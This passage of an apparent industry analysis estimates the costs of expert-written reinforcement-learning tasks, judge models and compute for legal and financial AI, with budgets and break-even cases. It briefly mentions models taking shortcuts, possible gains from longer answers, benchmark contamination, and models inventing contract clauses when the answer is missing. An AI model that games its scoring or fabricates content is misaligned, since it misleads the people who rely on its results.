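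Legal and financial tasks are harder to check. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the *ProfBench* criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Such revisions could explain much of the range from 10 to 20 hours, so a firm budgeting 10 hours may want to ask whether that includes rewriting.

Rejected tasks also cost money. *OfficeTown* kept 406 of the 1,051 candidate tasks in its review records, so it discarded about 1.6 for each one it kept. Some of the discarded tasks may have been sound but not needed for the benchmark. If a firm discarded tasks at that rate after spending 2.5 hours on each, the discarded tasks would add four hours, or $600, to each task it kept. The firm can lower this cost by reviewing a one-paragraph outline of each task before anyone writes the documents.

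Having a second expert solve a sample of the tasks blind is cheap by comparison. Vidgen and colleagues had experts do this for 96 of their benchmark's 480 tasks, at 1.37 hours per task. At $150 an hour, that comes to less than $20,000, or about $41 when spread over all 480 tasks.

### Judge calls

Judge calls cost about $12 in the small training run in *Autorubric*. The run trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, to follow complicated instructions. The 402 requests had an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria each, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers. Each of the 50 training steps used 32 requests with eight answers per request, so Gemini judged 12,800 answers at about a tenth of a cent each.

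The average score on the 81 held-out requests rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. Answers became a third shorter, so the model didn't gain points by writing more. However, the researchers used the same 81 requests to pick the best of ten saved versions, which probably exaggerates the gain. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini mark them, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the training worked, though it is good evidence that judging can be cheap.

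Longer documents cost more to mark. Marking 2,304 reports with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $629, or 27 cents each, in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research reports. Each report in a sample of 12 had about 300 criteria, many more than a typical legal task.

The cost of marking depends heavily on the choice of judge. *ProfBench* calculated that, at list prices, one full round of marking on half its data cost $41.46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.50 with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B set to reason briefly. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 1.5 points lower on a measure that combines agreement with experts and even-handedness between models. *Autorubric* found Gemini 3 Flash five to six times cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both judges ranked three research systems in the same order, but only Sonnet's marks showed a statistically significant difference between the top two. A panel of judges multiplies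 the cost by the number of judges. In *Autorubric*'s tests, asking the same model several times changed accuracy only slightly.

Harvey's training made more than 10,000 rollouts in each pass through its tasks. At 27 cents per rollout, judging would cost about $2,700 per pass. This is a rough estimate because Harvey used a different judge, but it is far smaller than the other costs. A firm should therefore care more about how few exploitable mistakes a judge makes than about its price.

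### Computing per task

Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, published the best-known estimate of how much computing each task uses. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start with the price of a large model's output, which was then $15 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for xAI's Grok 4. They assume 500,000 tokens per rollout and 64 rollouts per task:

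500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task and training run

They also assume that a laboratory uses each task in five runs, including experiments, which brings the total computing cost to $2,400 per task. They argue that a laboratory therefore shouldn't save money on tasks, because a poor task bought for $100 wastes far more money in computing than it saved.

The rollout length was a forecast. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues were seeing about 100,000 tokens per rollout and expected that to grow fivefold within a year. At 100,000 tokens, the cost is $96 per run, or $480 over five runs. The forecast was about right for long legal tasks, since Harvey's rollouts can use hundreds of thousands of tokens.

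Critics consider $2,400 too high for the average task. A public price includes the seller's profit, and the computing itself may cost a third as much. Many training tasks are also much shorter than half a million tokens. One critic estimates 100 to 1,000 rollouts over a task's life, at $0.10 to $1 for a long rollout, or $10 to $1,000 in all. Mechanize's 320 rollouts fall within the critic's range, so they disagree mostly about the cost of each rollout. The critic also expects laboratories to spend about ten times as much on computing as on tasks, because they can add processors faster than they can expand the writing of good tasks.

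Mechanize's figure of $480 of computing per task for a single training run seems reasonable for long professional tasks, because it lies between the figures from two runs on legal and other professional work. Mercor used about $500,000 of computing to train GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks, or roughly $280 per task. Harvey's run took up to about 216,000 GPU-hours (hours of one processor's time), which would cost $2.05 million at Nebius's price, or about $1,170 for each of 1,750 tasks. Assuming five uses of each task is harder to justify for a firm, which may train only once or twice before a better base model appears.

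At Mercor's price of $2,000, the tasks would cost about seven times as much as the computing for the GLM run and 1.7 times as much for Harvey's run. So a firm that trains an open-weight model on expert-written tasks will probably spend more on the tasks than on computing, whereas the critic expects laboratories to spend more on computing.

### The vendor's margin

If a vendor pays experts $1,500 to produce a task and charges $2,000 for it, it keeps 25% of the price, less than Mercor's recent gross margin of 33%.

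Foody says Mercor sets its prices partly from experts' pay, but also by estimating how much the customer would gain from a better model and working back to a price per task. The margin then depends on how unusual the task is. A firm that tells a vendor how much it expects to save may therefore pay more for the same hours. The firm would do better to ask for a quote based on hours and rates before discussing the benefits.

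### A budget for 1,750 legal tasks

The table estimates, in thousands of dollars, the cost of training a model on about as many legal tasks as Harvey used. The first column of figures assumes the firm hires experts for ten hours per task at $150 an hour, and the second assumes it buys finished tasks from a vendor at $2,000 each.

| Expense | Hiring experts | Buying tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks and verifiers | 2,625 | 3,500 |
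| Copy of one complex application | 300 | in the price |
| Blind solving of a fifth of the tasks | 126 | 126 |
| Judge calls for ten passes | 27 | 27 |
| 216,000 GPU-hours at $9.50 | 2,052 | 2,052 |
| Total | 5,130 | 5,705 |

These figures are estimates, not any firm's accounts. They use 2.4 hours as the time to solve a task blind, which is the experts' own estimate for the legal tasks in Mercor's benchmark. They assume ten passes and that the vendor's price covers the environment.

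The firm saves $575,000 by hiring the experts itself, but it must then pay people to recruit them and organise their 17,500 hours of work. A few recruiters and managers could use up most of the saving within a year. Avoiding the vendor's margin is therefore not a strong reason to build a set this large in-house. Confidentiality and knowledge of the firm's own standards are better reasons.

Neither column includes the engineers who run the training or the experiments that fail, which can cost more than the final run. Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million on development overall.

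The price of computing could change the total by more than a million dollars. In October, Thunder Compute (2026), a cloud company that compares its competitors' prices, listed the B300 at $7.10 an hour from Modal and $17.80 from Amazon. At those prices, the 216,000 hours would cost $1.53 million or $3.84 million. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a market price of $10.85 on 28 November, at which the hours would cost $2.34 million. A firm that needs 150 processors for two months can probably negotiate a discount, especially since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus of computing capacity. Nebius offers B300s from $0.99 an hour on terms that let it take them back at any time. Those terms suit rollouts, which a program can restart, better than weight updates.

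The cost of expert time varies even more. The next table shows only that cost, for 1,750 training tasks and for a set of 200, at Foody's rate of $150 an hour and at an assumed billing rate of $600.

| Hours per task | 1,750 tasks at $150 | 1,750 tasks at $600 | 200 tasks at $150 | 200 tasks at $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $525,000 | $2.1 million | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| 5 | $1.3 million | $5.25 million | $150,000 | $600,000 |
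| 10 | $2.6 million | $10.5 million | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| 20 | $5.25 million | $21 million | $600,000 | $2.4 million |

The billing rate is the right measure of what partners' time costs a law firm when they would otherwise be working for clients, because the firm loses those fees. It is too high for lawyers with spare time, or for a legal department that doesn't bill clients. The department's cost is salaries, plus whatever it pays outside lawyers to cover the work its own lawyers put aside. At $600 an hour, a task that takes more than three hours and twenty minutes to write is cheaper to buy for $2,000. A law firm should therefore use its partners only for the criteria that nobody else can write.

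Using a model to generate tasks changes the budget most. If a model writes the 1,750 training tasks and a lawyer spends half an hour checking each one at $150 an hour, the checking costs about $131,000. If lawyers also write 200 held-out tasks at ten hours each, expert time costs about $431,000 in total, a sixth of the original $2.6 million, and computing becomes the largest expense. This saving depends on half an hour being long enough for a lawyer to find what the model left out.

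Mechanize warns that faulty tasks waste computing, but that waste alone doesn't justify checking every task. If a tenth of the 1,750 tasks were useless, the firm would waste about $205,000 of computing, while having a second lawyer solve every task blind would cost $630,000. Having the second lawyer solve a fifth of them would cost $126,000 and should reveal faults that many tasks share, which the firm can then correct throughout the set.

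### A budget for 200 tasks used only for measurement

At ten hours per task, a 200-task set takes a lawyer 2,000 hours, or about one working year. At $150 an hour, that costs $300,000. A vendor charging $2,000 per task would charge $400,000 for the same set. Having someone solve 40 of the tasks blind adds about $14,000. If the tasks use ordinary files, the environment may take only a few weeks of an engineer's time.

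A legal department can spend much less. If it starts from its own agreements and policy, a lawyer might need only two hours per task, which reduces the cost of expert time to $60,000. A first set of 50 such tasks would cost $15,000. Fifty tasks are enough to find a model's common faults, but too few to detect small differences between models.

After that, the department can test a new model for about $6,000. If the model attempts every task three times and each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at Mechanize's price of $15 per million, the 600 attempts cost $4,500. Most open-weight models are cheaper to run. Judging the results at 27 cents each adds $162, and a lawyer who spends 15 minutes on each of 40 memos that narrowly failed adds ten hours, or $1,500. If a lawyer marked all 600 memos at the same speed instead, the test would cost $27,000, including the model's attempts.

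## How the costs have changed since 2020

In 2020, AI developers bought small judgements, such as which of two summaries was better, from people who didn't need professional qualifications. Nobody was yet selling a legal task for $2,000. Prices have risen enormously since then, mostly because buyers now want a different product. No one has published a consistent price series for these years, and the available figures, which come from research papers, interviews and job advertisements, measure different things.

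### Comparisons and sample answers

Small online jobs were already very cheap before 2020. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 2,676 people doing 3.8 million jobs on Amazon's marketplace for such work. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, counting unpaid time such as searching for jobs, and only 4% earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average customer paid over $11 an hour, more than five times what the median worker earned, because the customers who paid least posted far more of the work.

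Developers first bought human judgements, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shows. Workers from the freelance site Upwork and two labelling companies compared pairs of summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one was better. Combining three workers' judgements raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually had each pair judged once so that they could cover more pairs.

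The work soon became harder. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions by searching the web, most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. They took about ten minutes to compare two answers and fifteen to produce a sample answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic tried to pay well above California's minimum wage. At $15 an hour, roughly that minimum, a ten-minute comparison would cost $2.50.

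*The Secret Life of Data Labelers* gives a range for data labellers' pay from $1 an hour in Kenya to $25 or more in the United States. TIME found that people in Kenya who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

### Rubrics, environments and company archives

Brendan Foody told Sequoia Capital that demand shifted towards lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers as 2024 approached. Mercor's first big project was for deep research, in which a model searches the web and writes a report. The experts wrote rubrics for it but didn't have to fill mock software with files.

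By October 2025, Mercor was advertising $150 an hour for poets. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody says an AI lab can afford this rate because billions of users benefit from what a poet teaches the model once. A legal department paying the same rate has to recover the cost from the work of a few dozen lawyers.

Demand for environments grew quickly in 2025. Barber and Denain cite a September report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

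Most recently, buyers have turned to the records of real companies. 新浪网's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, says Mercor was looking for failed or acquired start-ups and offering up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for their chats, email, files and code. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese account of the industry from November, gives prices for smaller pieces. A record of a user's actions can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430), and a complete record of a piece of work about 10,000 yuan ($1,400). To turn a record into a task, someone still has to write the instruction and the verifier.

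### What has become cheaper

Having a model score an answer now costs almost nothing compared with paying a person to do it. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) estimated, from Google Cloud's prices, that a person's label on a 304-word example cost 67 cents. When people labelled only 15% of the examples and a model labelled the rest, the average fell to about 10 cents, nearly all of it for the people. Most of the saving on short answers was therefore available by 2024. The main improvement since then is that a cheap judge can do more. The judge in the *Autorubric* training run checked about seven criteria per answer for a tenth of a cent.

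Drafting has become cheaper too. Mercor's experts can ask an AI assistant where a model went wrong in a recorded attempt, though Foody didn't say how many hours this saves.

According to 虎嗅网, models often failed evaluations in 2025 because the underlying systems broke, and running many tasks at once could crash the environment. Such failures were much rarer in 2026, so less computing was wasted. Prices for copies of applications have probably fallen too, since coding models can write much of the software and competition has grown, but nobody has published prices for the same copy in two different years. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. They believe Anthropic works with over a dozen of them partly to drive prices down.

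Firms also save engineers' time by using free libraries and hosted training services instead of writing their own systems. But Nebius raised some of its processor rental prices by as much as 21% in October 2026.

### What has become more expensive

Most of the increase comes from the extra time experts spend on each task. A *WebGPT* comparison took ten minutes, while the task in Foody's example takes ten hours, sixty times as long. If pay also rose from $15 to $150 an hour, the labour cost per task went from $2.50 to $1,500, or 600 times as much.

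But the cost of a judgement has risen far less than the price of a task suggests, because a comparison records one verdict on two answers, while a task with a verifier can score any number of attempts. Mechanize assumes 64 attempts in each of five training runs, which brings the $1,500 to about $4.70 per scored attempt. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the price of a comparison, because developers used the old comparisons to train a second model that could score new answers.

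Tasks take longer to write partly because models keep solving the easy ones. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai's early-2026 commentary for data companies, says Anthropic's Opus 4.5 already solved, on its first attempt, most of the coding tasks that hired experts produced. A task is no use for training if the model always solves it or never does, so task writers have to aim for a difficulty in between, which changes with every new model.

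The RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* reports that the length of task that leading models complete half the time is doubling about every seven months. If training tasks had to lengthen at that rate, a ten-hour task would become a 33-hour task after a year and pass 100 hours within two years. Foody expects laboratories to want tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. If writing them took as long as doing them, each would cost $15,000 to $150,000 at $150 an hour.

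The experts are also more senior. Chirag Mahapatra, a Mercor vice-president, told 虎嗅网 that early workers sorted spam and marked stop signs in photographs. Mercor later hired mathematics olympiad medallists and people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard to write out solutions and scoring standards. Now even a very good programmer may not be enough. Mercor wants to see how that person connects different tools inside a customer-management system, because the tasks have to come from that kind of work.

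Checking takes more work than it did in 2020 because the tasks have grown. A second opinion then meant having another worker read the same two summaries, but a blind solve of a legal task can take hours. seanzcai describes several layers of checks, in which operations staff review the contributors, engineers review the operations staff, and everyone reviews the finished dataset. seanzcai also warns that contractors paid $20 an hour take shortcuts, as models do.

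Some buyers have also become stricter. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese model developers have begun to calculate the return on their purchases and test how much each dataset contributes, and they have blacklisted suppliers that delivered messy data. Some tasks now have 40 or 50 rubric criteria, and a few have over 100, which raises the price.

### From salaries to inference

Mercor's own accounts show some work moving from people to models, though less than a widely repeated comparison suggests. Foody wrote in the company's November 2026 funding announcement, "We already spend 3x as much on inference as on employee salaries". This compares the cost of running AI models with employee salaries and doesn't mention the contractors who write the tasks. Mercor had just over 300 employees in October 2025, while 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about these contractors, reports that about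 30,000 professionals work on the platform each week.

Mercor almost certainly still spends more on contractors than on inference. Contractors receive about two-thirds of its revenue. If the company isn't losing money, salaries and inference must both fit in the remaining third. At three times the cost of salaries, inference can take at most a quarter of revenue, so contractors' pay would be at least 2.7 times the inference bill.

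Foody says this spending on models makes his team better at their jobs, but he doesn't say what the models do. Some of the uses are known from other sources. A model interviews applicants, other models help fill the data rooms, and testing a task's difficulty requires running a model on it repeatedly. The work that has moved from employees to models is therefore probably recruiting, preparation and checking. A firm that builds its own set can expect a similar saving on administration, but it will still need its lawyers' time.

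### A dearer task and a cheaper improvement

The price of a task is only part of what it costs a firm to improve a model. Suppose the legal department wants to raise its all-pass rate on supplier contracts by ten percentage points. The task prices and numbers of tasks in this example are invented, but the computing costs, $280 or $1,170 per task, are those estimated earlier for the GLM 4.7 and Tenet runs.

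| Kind of task | Price per task | Tasks needed | All tasks | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, written by experts | $500 | 2,000 | $1,000,000 | $560,000 | $1,560,000 |
| Long, written by experts | $2,000 | 300 | $600,000 | $351,000 | $951,000 |
| Generated, hardly checked | $50 | 12,000 | $600,000 | $3,360,000 | $3,960,000 |

The long task costs four times as much as the short one, but the same improvement costs 39% less with long tasks. That can happen if the model already passes most of the short tasks, or if the long tasks' verifiers separate good attempts from bad ones more reliably. The generated tasks are the cheapest to buy but the most expensive to use, because the model has to attempt thousands that it learns little from. With better checking, the firm might need only 1,000 of them, which would make them by far the cheapest choice.

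New open-weight models have changed the costs even more. In February 2026 Mercor needed 1,800 tasks and $500,000 of computing to bring GLM 4.7 to 26.6% on the legal tasks in its benchmark. Kimi K3 later scored 58.8% without any such training. Mercor revised the benchmark between the two results, which raised scores, but the revision is unlikely to explain a difference this large. A firm can now match GLM 4.7's result for the cost of downloading and running a model, but improving on Kimi K3's score by ten points would require tasks that Kimi K3 still fails.

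### Pay in late 2026

Advertised pay varies too widely for a single rate to represent the market. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for civil rights attorneys in October, and *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms were recruiting specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more. 凤凰网's article describes a writer who saw an advertisement, linked to Mercor's site, for copywriting from $45 an hour. She applied weeks later through a separate invitation, and her first project paid her to write questions, ideal answers and criteria. Each task took her several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Mercor paused the project after two days and later cancelled it.

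*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, showed a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026 across 3,262 rates advertised on the board, with a typical range of $35 to $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same board, compares platforms over the preceding four weeks. The platforms' medians ran from $20 to $141 an hour for law and from $18 to $180 for finance and accounting. Part of the gap comes from hiring in different countries, but among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median was still $300 and Volga Partners' was $24.

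Foody's $150 an hour is a reasonable budget figure for experienced lawyers, but it is above the highest median rate for law on any platform. Advertised rates leave out the vendor's margin and don't show how many hours of work a contractor will get.

### Why the quotations don't form a trend

These are some of the figures that someone might be tempted to join into a line.

| Date | What the figure covers | Figure | Source |
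|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Time to compare two answers | 10 minutes | *WebGPT* |
| 2024 | A person's label on a short text | $0.67 | *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* |
| October 2025 | A poet's pay | $150 an hour | Conversations with Tyler |
| January 2026 | One task, usual range | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Mid-2026 | One task, Mercor's full range | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
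| November 2026 | Record of a complete piece of work, in China | about $1,400 | 虎嗅网 |

Quotations from different interviews can't be read as a trend. The top price seems to rise fivefold between January and mid-2026, but the sources were describing different things. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave the prices they usually saw across the industry, and also mentioned rare tasks at $20,000, while Foody gave the extremes at one company. The figure of $150 an hour in both October 2025 and mid-2026 doesn't show that pay was stable, since one figure was for poets and the other came from a worked example. To find out whether prices are rising, a firm would have to send the same specification to the same vendors each year.

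### Forecasts of task prices

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize predicted in August 2025 that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. They expected spending on each task to rise in step with computing, and buyers to replace automatically generated tasks and cheap contractors with full-time experts who spend months on a project. One critic thought the price forecast was perhaps ten times too high for the average environment.

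A year later, Mercor's legal tasks at $2,000 were close to the predicted level, but the usual range that Barber and Denain reported in January was mostly below it. The prediction seems to have been about right for expensive professional work and too high for ordinary tasks. Laboratories can afford more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. If spending per task grew as fast, a $2,000 task would cost $8,000 a year later. But a laboratory can also use extra computing on more tasks or larger models. Mechanize also sells tasks, so it benefits if buyers expect to pay more.

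Prices may be falling because tasks can be generated automatically, several buyers can share the cost of a dataset, and new suppliers are competing for business. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated system that turned 450,000 proposed software changes into 21,336 checked programming tasks, and another that creates more tasks by having a model plant errors in working code. They see considerable promise in model-written rubrics, although laboratories were still mainly buying human work. They also report that Chinese investors are backing new suppliers that would undercut Western ones.

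There are limits to how far costs can fall. Hall argues that developers found the text for a model's initial training on the internet, where people had posted it for other reasons, but that someone has to make the tasks. Vendors also can't keep selling a developer the same material. According to 虎嗅网, a developer may rewrite 100,000 purchased legal items into 300,000, so the vendor has to move to another branch of law.

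Both forecasts are probably right, but about different tasks. Routine tasks that a model can generate and a program can check should become very cheap, while tasks that the best models can barely do will probably cost more. A legal department needs few of these harder tasks. Its supplier contracts won't get longer as models improve, and it can keep using its existing tasks to compare new models until all the models pass them.

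## Whether a firm's own set repays its cost

A firm with its own tasks can test each new model for a few thousand dollars. Training on those tasks costs far more, and the firm gets that money back only if the trained model is better or cheaper than the best model it could rent. Few firms have published such a comparison, and one of the most detailed comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater.

### Bridgewater's document triage

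Bridgewater's analysts sort through news, research, central bank papers and email to find what is worth reading. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, from June 2026, describes training a model on six parts of this job. In three tasks, the model judges whether a document is relevant, for example to the direction of interest rates. In the others, it finds where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email, and identifies which research notes contain new analysis and where that analysis ends. The correct answers are the ones Bridgewater's own investors gave.

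Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were right about half the time when given a plain instruction. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and changed some of the questions. They also added a label for news that is relevant but uninteresting, such as a small company's share offering. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best rented model reached 78.2%. Software that rewrites instructions automatically did not raise accuracy further. The investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

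Bridgewater first bought training labels from vendors whose workers weren't investment experts. Many labels were wrong, and models trained on them did poorly. To save its experts' time, the team trained a model on the bought labels and had the experts review only the documents where the model's label differed from the bought one. The final test used a held-out set.

The trained model, based on the open-weight Qwen3-235B, scored 84.7%, up from 44.8% before training. It made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best rented model and cost 13.8 times less to run per task. But ordinary GRPO alone raised accuracy only to 73.5%, below the rented model. The rest of the gain came from changes to the training method, such as rotating between the six tasks instead of mixing them. Removing any one of the three most important changes lowered accuracy to below 75%. A firm with the same labels but a less skilled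 technical team could have spent the money and ended up with a worse model than it could rent.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from the two companies' own evaluation, and that Thinking Machines sells the training service Bridgewater used. The account doesn't give the number of test documents or the cost of the labels. It also doesn't mention the cheaper option of showing a rented model a few similar labelled documents with each new one. The result is still credible for this kind of work, because no outside model could know what Bridgewater's investors find interesting. But the experts' written instructions raised the rented models' accuracy by about 25 points, while training put Bridgewater's model only 6.5 points ahead of the best of them.

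### Scale's database and contract tests

In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops*, Chan, Kalmath and colleagues (2025) describe two projects at the data vendor Scale AI. They say their trained models beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but of these, the detailed results include only GPT-5, and only for one project.

In the other project, a model turned an insurance company's questions about its financial data into database queries. Experts wrote 506 examples, and a program checked whether each query returned the right result. The data was too sensitive to send to an outside model, so Scale compared its trained model only with open-weight Qwen models, the largest of which scored 21.9%. Training raised accuracy from 18.8% to 40.6% according to the main text, or to 46.9% according to the summary. That is a large gain, and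 the comparison is the right one for an insurer that can't use an outside model. But the comparison doesn't show that a frontier model would have done worse, and even at the higher score, more than half the queries were wrong.

The legal project used about 4,000 questions on 30 real contracts, with answers checked by practising lawyers. The trained model scored 83.6%, against 79.6% for the best alternative. When a contract didn't contain the answer, the trained model wrongly supplied one 21% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5. The second result matters more to a legal department, because an invented clause can do more harm than a missed one.

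The four-point lead was fragile. In a separate run with a small model, leaving 500 faulty questions in the training data lowered accuracy by five points. Chan and colleagues also don't say whether the test questions came from contracts the model hadn't trained on, which matters with only 30 contracts.

GPT-5 is also several generations old. In January 2026, Vidgen and colleagues reported a best score of 25.9% on the corporate law tasks in Mercor's benchmark. By October, GPT-6 Astra completed 73.4%, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*. Some of that increase came from Mercor making the tasks clearer. Even so, a four-point lead over a model from 2025 gives a firm little reason to expect a lead over the models it can rent now.

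The same problem affects a result from Ramp, the financial software company. Prime Intellect's *Nemotron 3* reports that a small Qwen model trained on Ramp's own spreadsheet work scored 66.25%, compared with 61.88% for Claude Opus 4.6, and was about 27% faster. Both percentages would fit a test of 160 questions, and if so, the lead was seven questions. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6 with much stronger models, though Ramp's model is probably still faster.

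### A break-even calculation

A firm can estimate how much work a trained model must do to repay its cost:

tasks to break even = (cost of the set + cost of training) ÷ saving per task

The saving has two parts. The trained model may be cheaper to run, and it may fail less often, which saves the cost of correcting failures:

saving per task = reduction in running cost + (rise in pass rate × cost of correcting a failure)

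The table applies this to a company that sorts two million documents a month and a legal department that reviews 500 contracts a month. Each spends $1 million, which would buy 300 legal tasks at Mercor's price and leave $400,000 for computing and engineers. Each gains the 6.5 points that Bridgewater reported. The running and correction costs for the documents come from theCUBE Research, a technology research firm. For the contracts, the calculation assumes that a lawyer paid $150 an hour takes an hour to correct a failed memo, and that the rented model costs $7.50 per contract and the trained one $2.50.

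| | Sorting documents | Reviewing contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 2,000,000 | 500 |
| Cost of the set and training | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Saved on running the model, per task | $0.075 | $5.00 |
| Saved on corrections, per task | $0.13 | $9.75 |
| Total saving per task | $0.205 | $14.75 |
| Tasks to break even | 4.9 million | 67,800 |
| Time to break even | 2.4 months | 11 years |

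The legal department saves 72 times as much per task as the document company but handles about one four-thousandth as many tasks. The cost of maintaining the trained model makes its position worse. theCUBE Research allows $448,000 a year more for staff than a firm would need if it rented, and $113,000 a year for retraining. With those costs, the document company still breaks even in about three months. The legal department never would at its current volume, because even if training eliminated every failure, it would save about $226,000 a year, less than half the additional cost. To recover its money in two years, it would have to review about 6,000 contracts a month.

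A cheaper project could change the answer. If the department generated tasks from its own contracts, trained a small model on a hosted service and needed no new staff, it might spend $100,000 and break even in 14 months. This estimate optimistically assumes that the smaller project would achieve the same 6.5-point gain.

If a lawyer reads every memo before signing it, the firm pays for that reading whichever model wrote the memo, so a more accurate model lowers the correction cost only by reducing the time spent on repairs. It saves reading time only if the firm trusts it enough to check a sample of the memos instead of all of them.

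### theCUBE Research's three-year model

The full model from theCUBE Research compares six strategies over three years. Its high-volume case is the document company above. Its low-volume case has 100,000 tasks a month, and each failure costs $60 to correct. Each task uses 28,000 tokens. Building the trained model costs about $710,000: $240,000 for 300 tasks, $300,000 for 2,000 hours of experts' time, $150,000 for the evaluation software, and about $20,000 for computing.

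| | Renting a frontier model | Training and renting the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| High volume, three years | $37.6 million | $25.3 million |
| Low volume, three years | $47.9 million | $35.9 million |

Correcting failures makes up at least 83% of the total in all four cases, so the result depends mostly on the pass rates. theCUBE Research concludes that, at 100,000 tasks a month, training pays for itself once a failure costs more than about $8.90 to correct. The formula above gives $9.10 with the same inputs. If training didn't improve quality, the firm would need roughly a million tasks a month for lower running costs to justify the project.

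Both pass rates come from Bridgewater, and theCUBE Research admits that it relies on one study in one field. If training raised the pass rate by three points instead of 6.5, the saving in the low-volume case would fall from 25% to about 9%. The least realistic assumption is that the rented model's pass rate stays at 78.2% for three years. If it averaged 5.6 points higher over that time, the low-volume saving would disappear.

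theCUBE Research also wrongly assumes that training cuts the model's token use by 58%, though this error affects the total less. It credits the figure to Harvey's Tenet, but Harvey attributes it to a separate small model that had studied an invented law firm's files. Fireworks AI's *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* puts Tenet's cost at $5.92 per task, slightly above the $5.62 for untrained Kimi K3. Mercor's trained GLM 4.7 used about two million tokens per attempt, four times as many as before training, according to Foody and colleagues. Training can make a model cheaper to run if the reward favours that, but a firm shouldn't budget for the saving before measuring it.

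A firm could also reduce the cost of the rented model, in this example from 8 cents per task to 1.8 cents, by reusing stored text and sending easy requests to a smaller model. theCUBE Research cites AT&T, which cut costs by up to 56% in this way and lost about 2% in quality. A firm that mainly wants a lower bill should try this first.

### How specific the tasks must be

The cost of a set depends heavily on whether the firm needs tasks about its own work or can train on someone else's. Harvey's results suggest that training on general legal tasks also improves performance on other legal work. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet scored 74.0% on Mercor's corporate law tasks, which it had not trained on. That is 6.5 points more than Kimi K3 scored in the same software without this training. On Redline Bench, a test of contract negotiation from the legal company Crosby, the score rose from 49.3%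 to 55.5% in Crosby's software.

Skills can also transfer from very different work. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that training GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer support department with 23 tools improved its performance on tasks outside that simulation. These gains, like the GLM 4.7 model's gains in medicine after training on law and finance, probably come from better working habits, such as finding the right file and checking an intermediate result.

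A company's private standards don't transfer in this way. If a standard is a plain rule, such as a minimum liability cap, the firm can put it in the model's instructions. Firm-specific training tasks are worth their price when experts apply a standard consistently but can't write it down well enough for a model to follow, as at Bridgewater. Forrester, an advisory firm, similarly expects the largest gains at companies whose data distinguishes them from competitors.

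Free tasks may be enough for general skill. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, all 1,749 of Harvey's public legal tasks are available with their rubrics and software under a licence that allows commercial use. At $2,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 million. For tasks from other professions, a firm can look at the ready-made sets in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which lists more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields.

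Public tasks are less reliable for choosing a model. Mercor wrote 50 new tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified, the public programming benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 93.5% on the original and 82.0% on the extended version, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 82.9% and 82.7%. Fifty tasks give only a rough measure, and Mercor has an interest in the result because it sells new tasks, but Claude's lead of more than ten points disappeared. Some models may have seen the public tasks in training or may be better at that particular kind of task. A legal department could therefore train a model on Harvey's public tasks and test it on a few hundred of its own that no model developer has seen.

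### When the next base model is better

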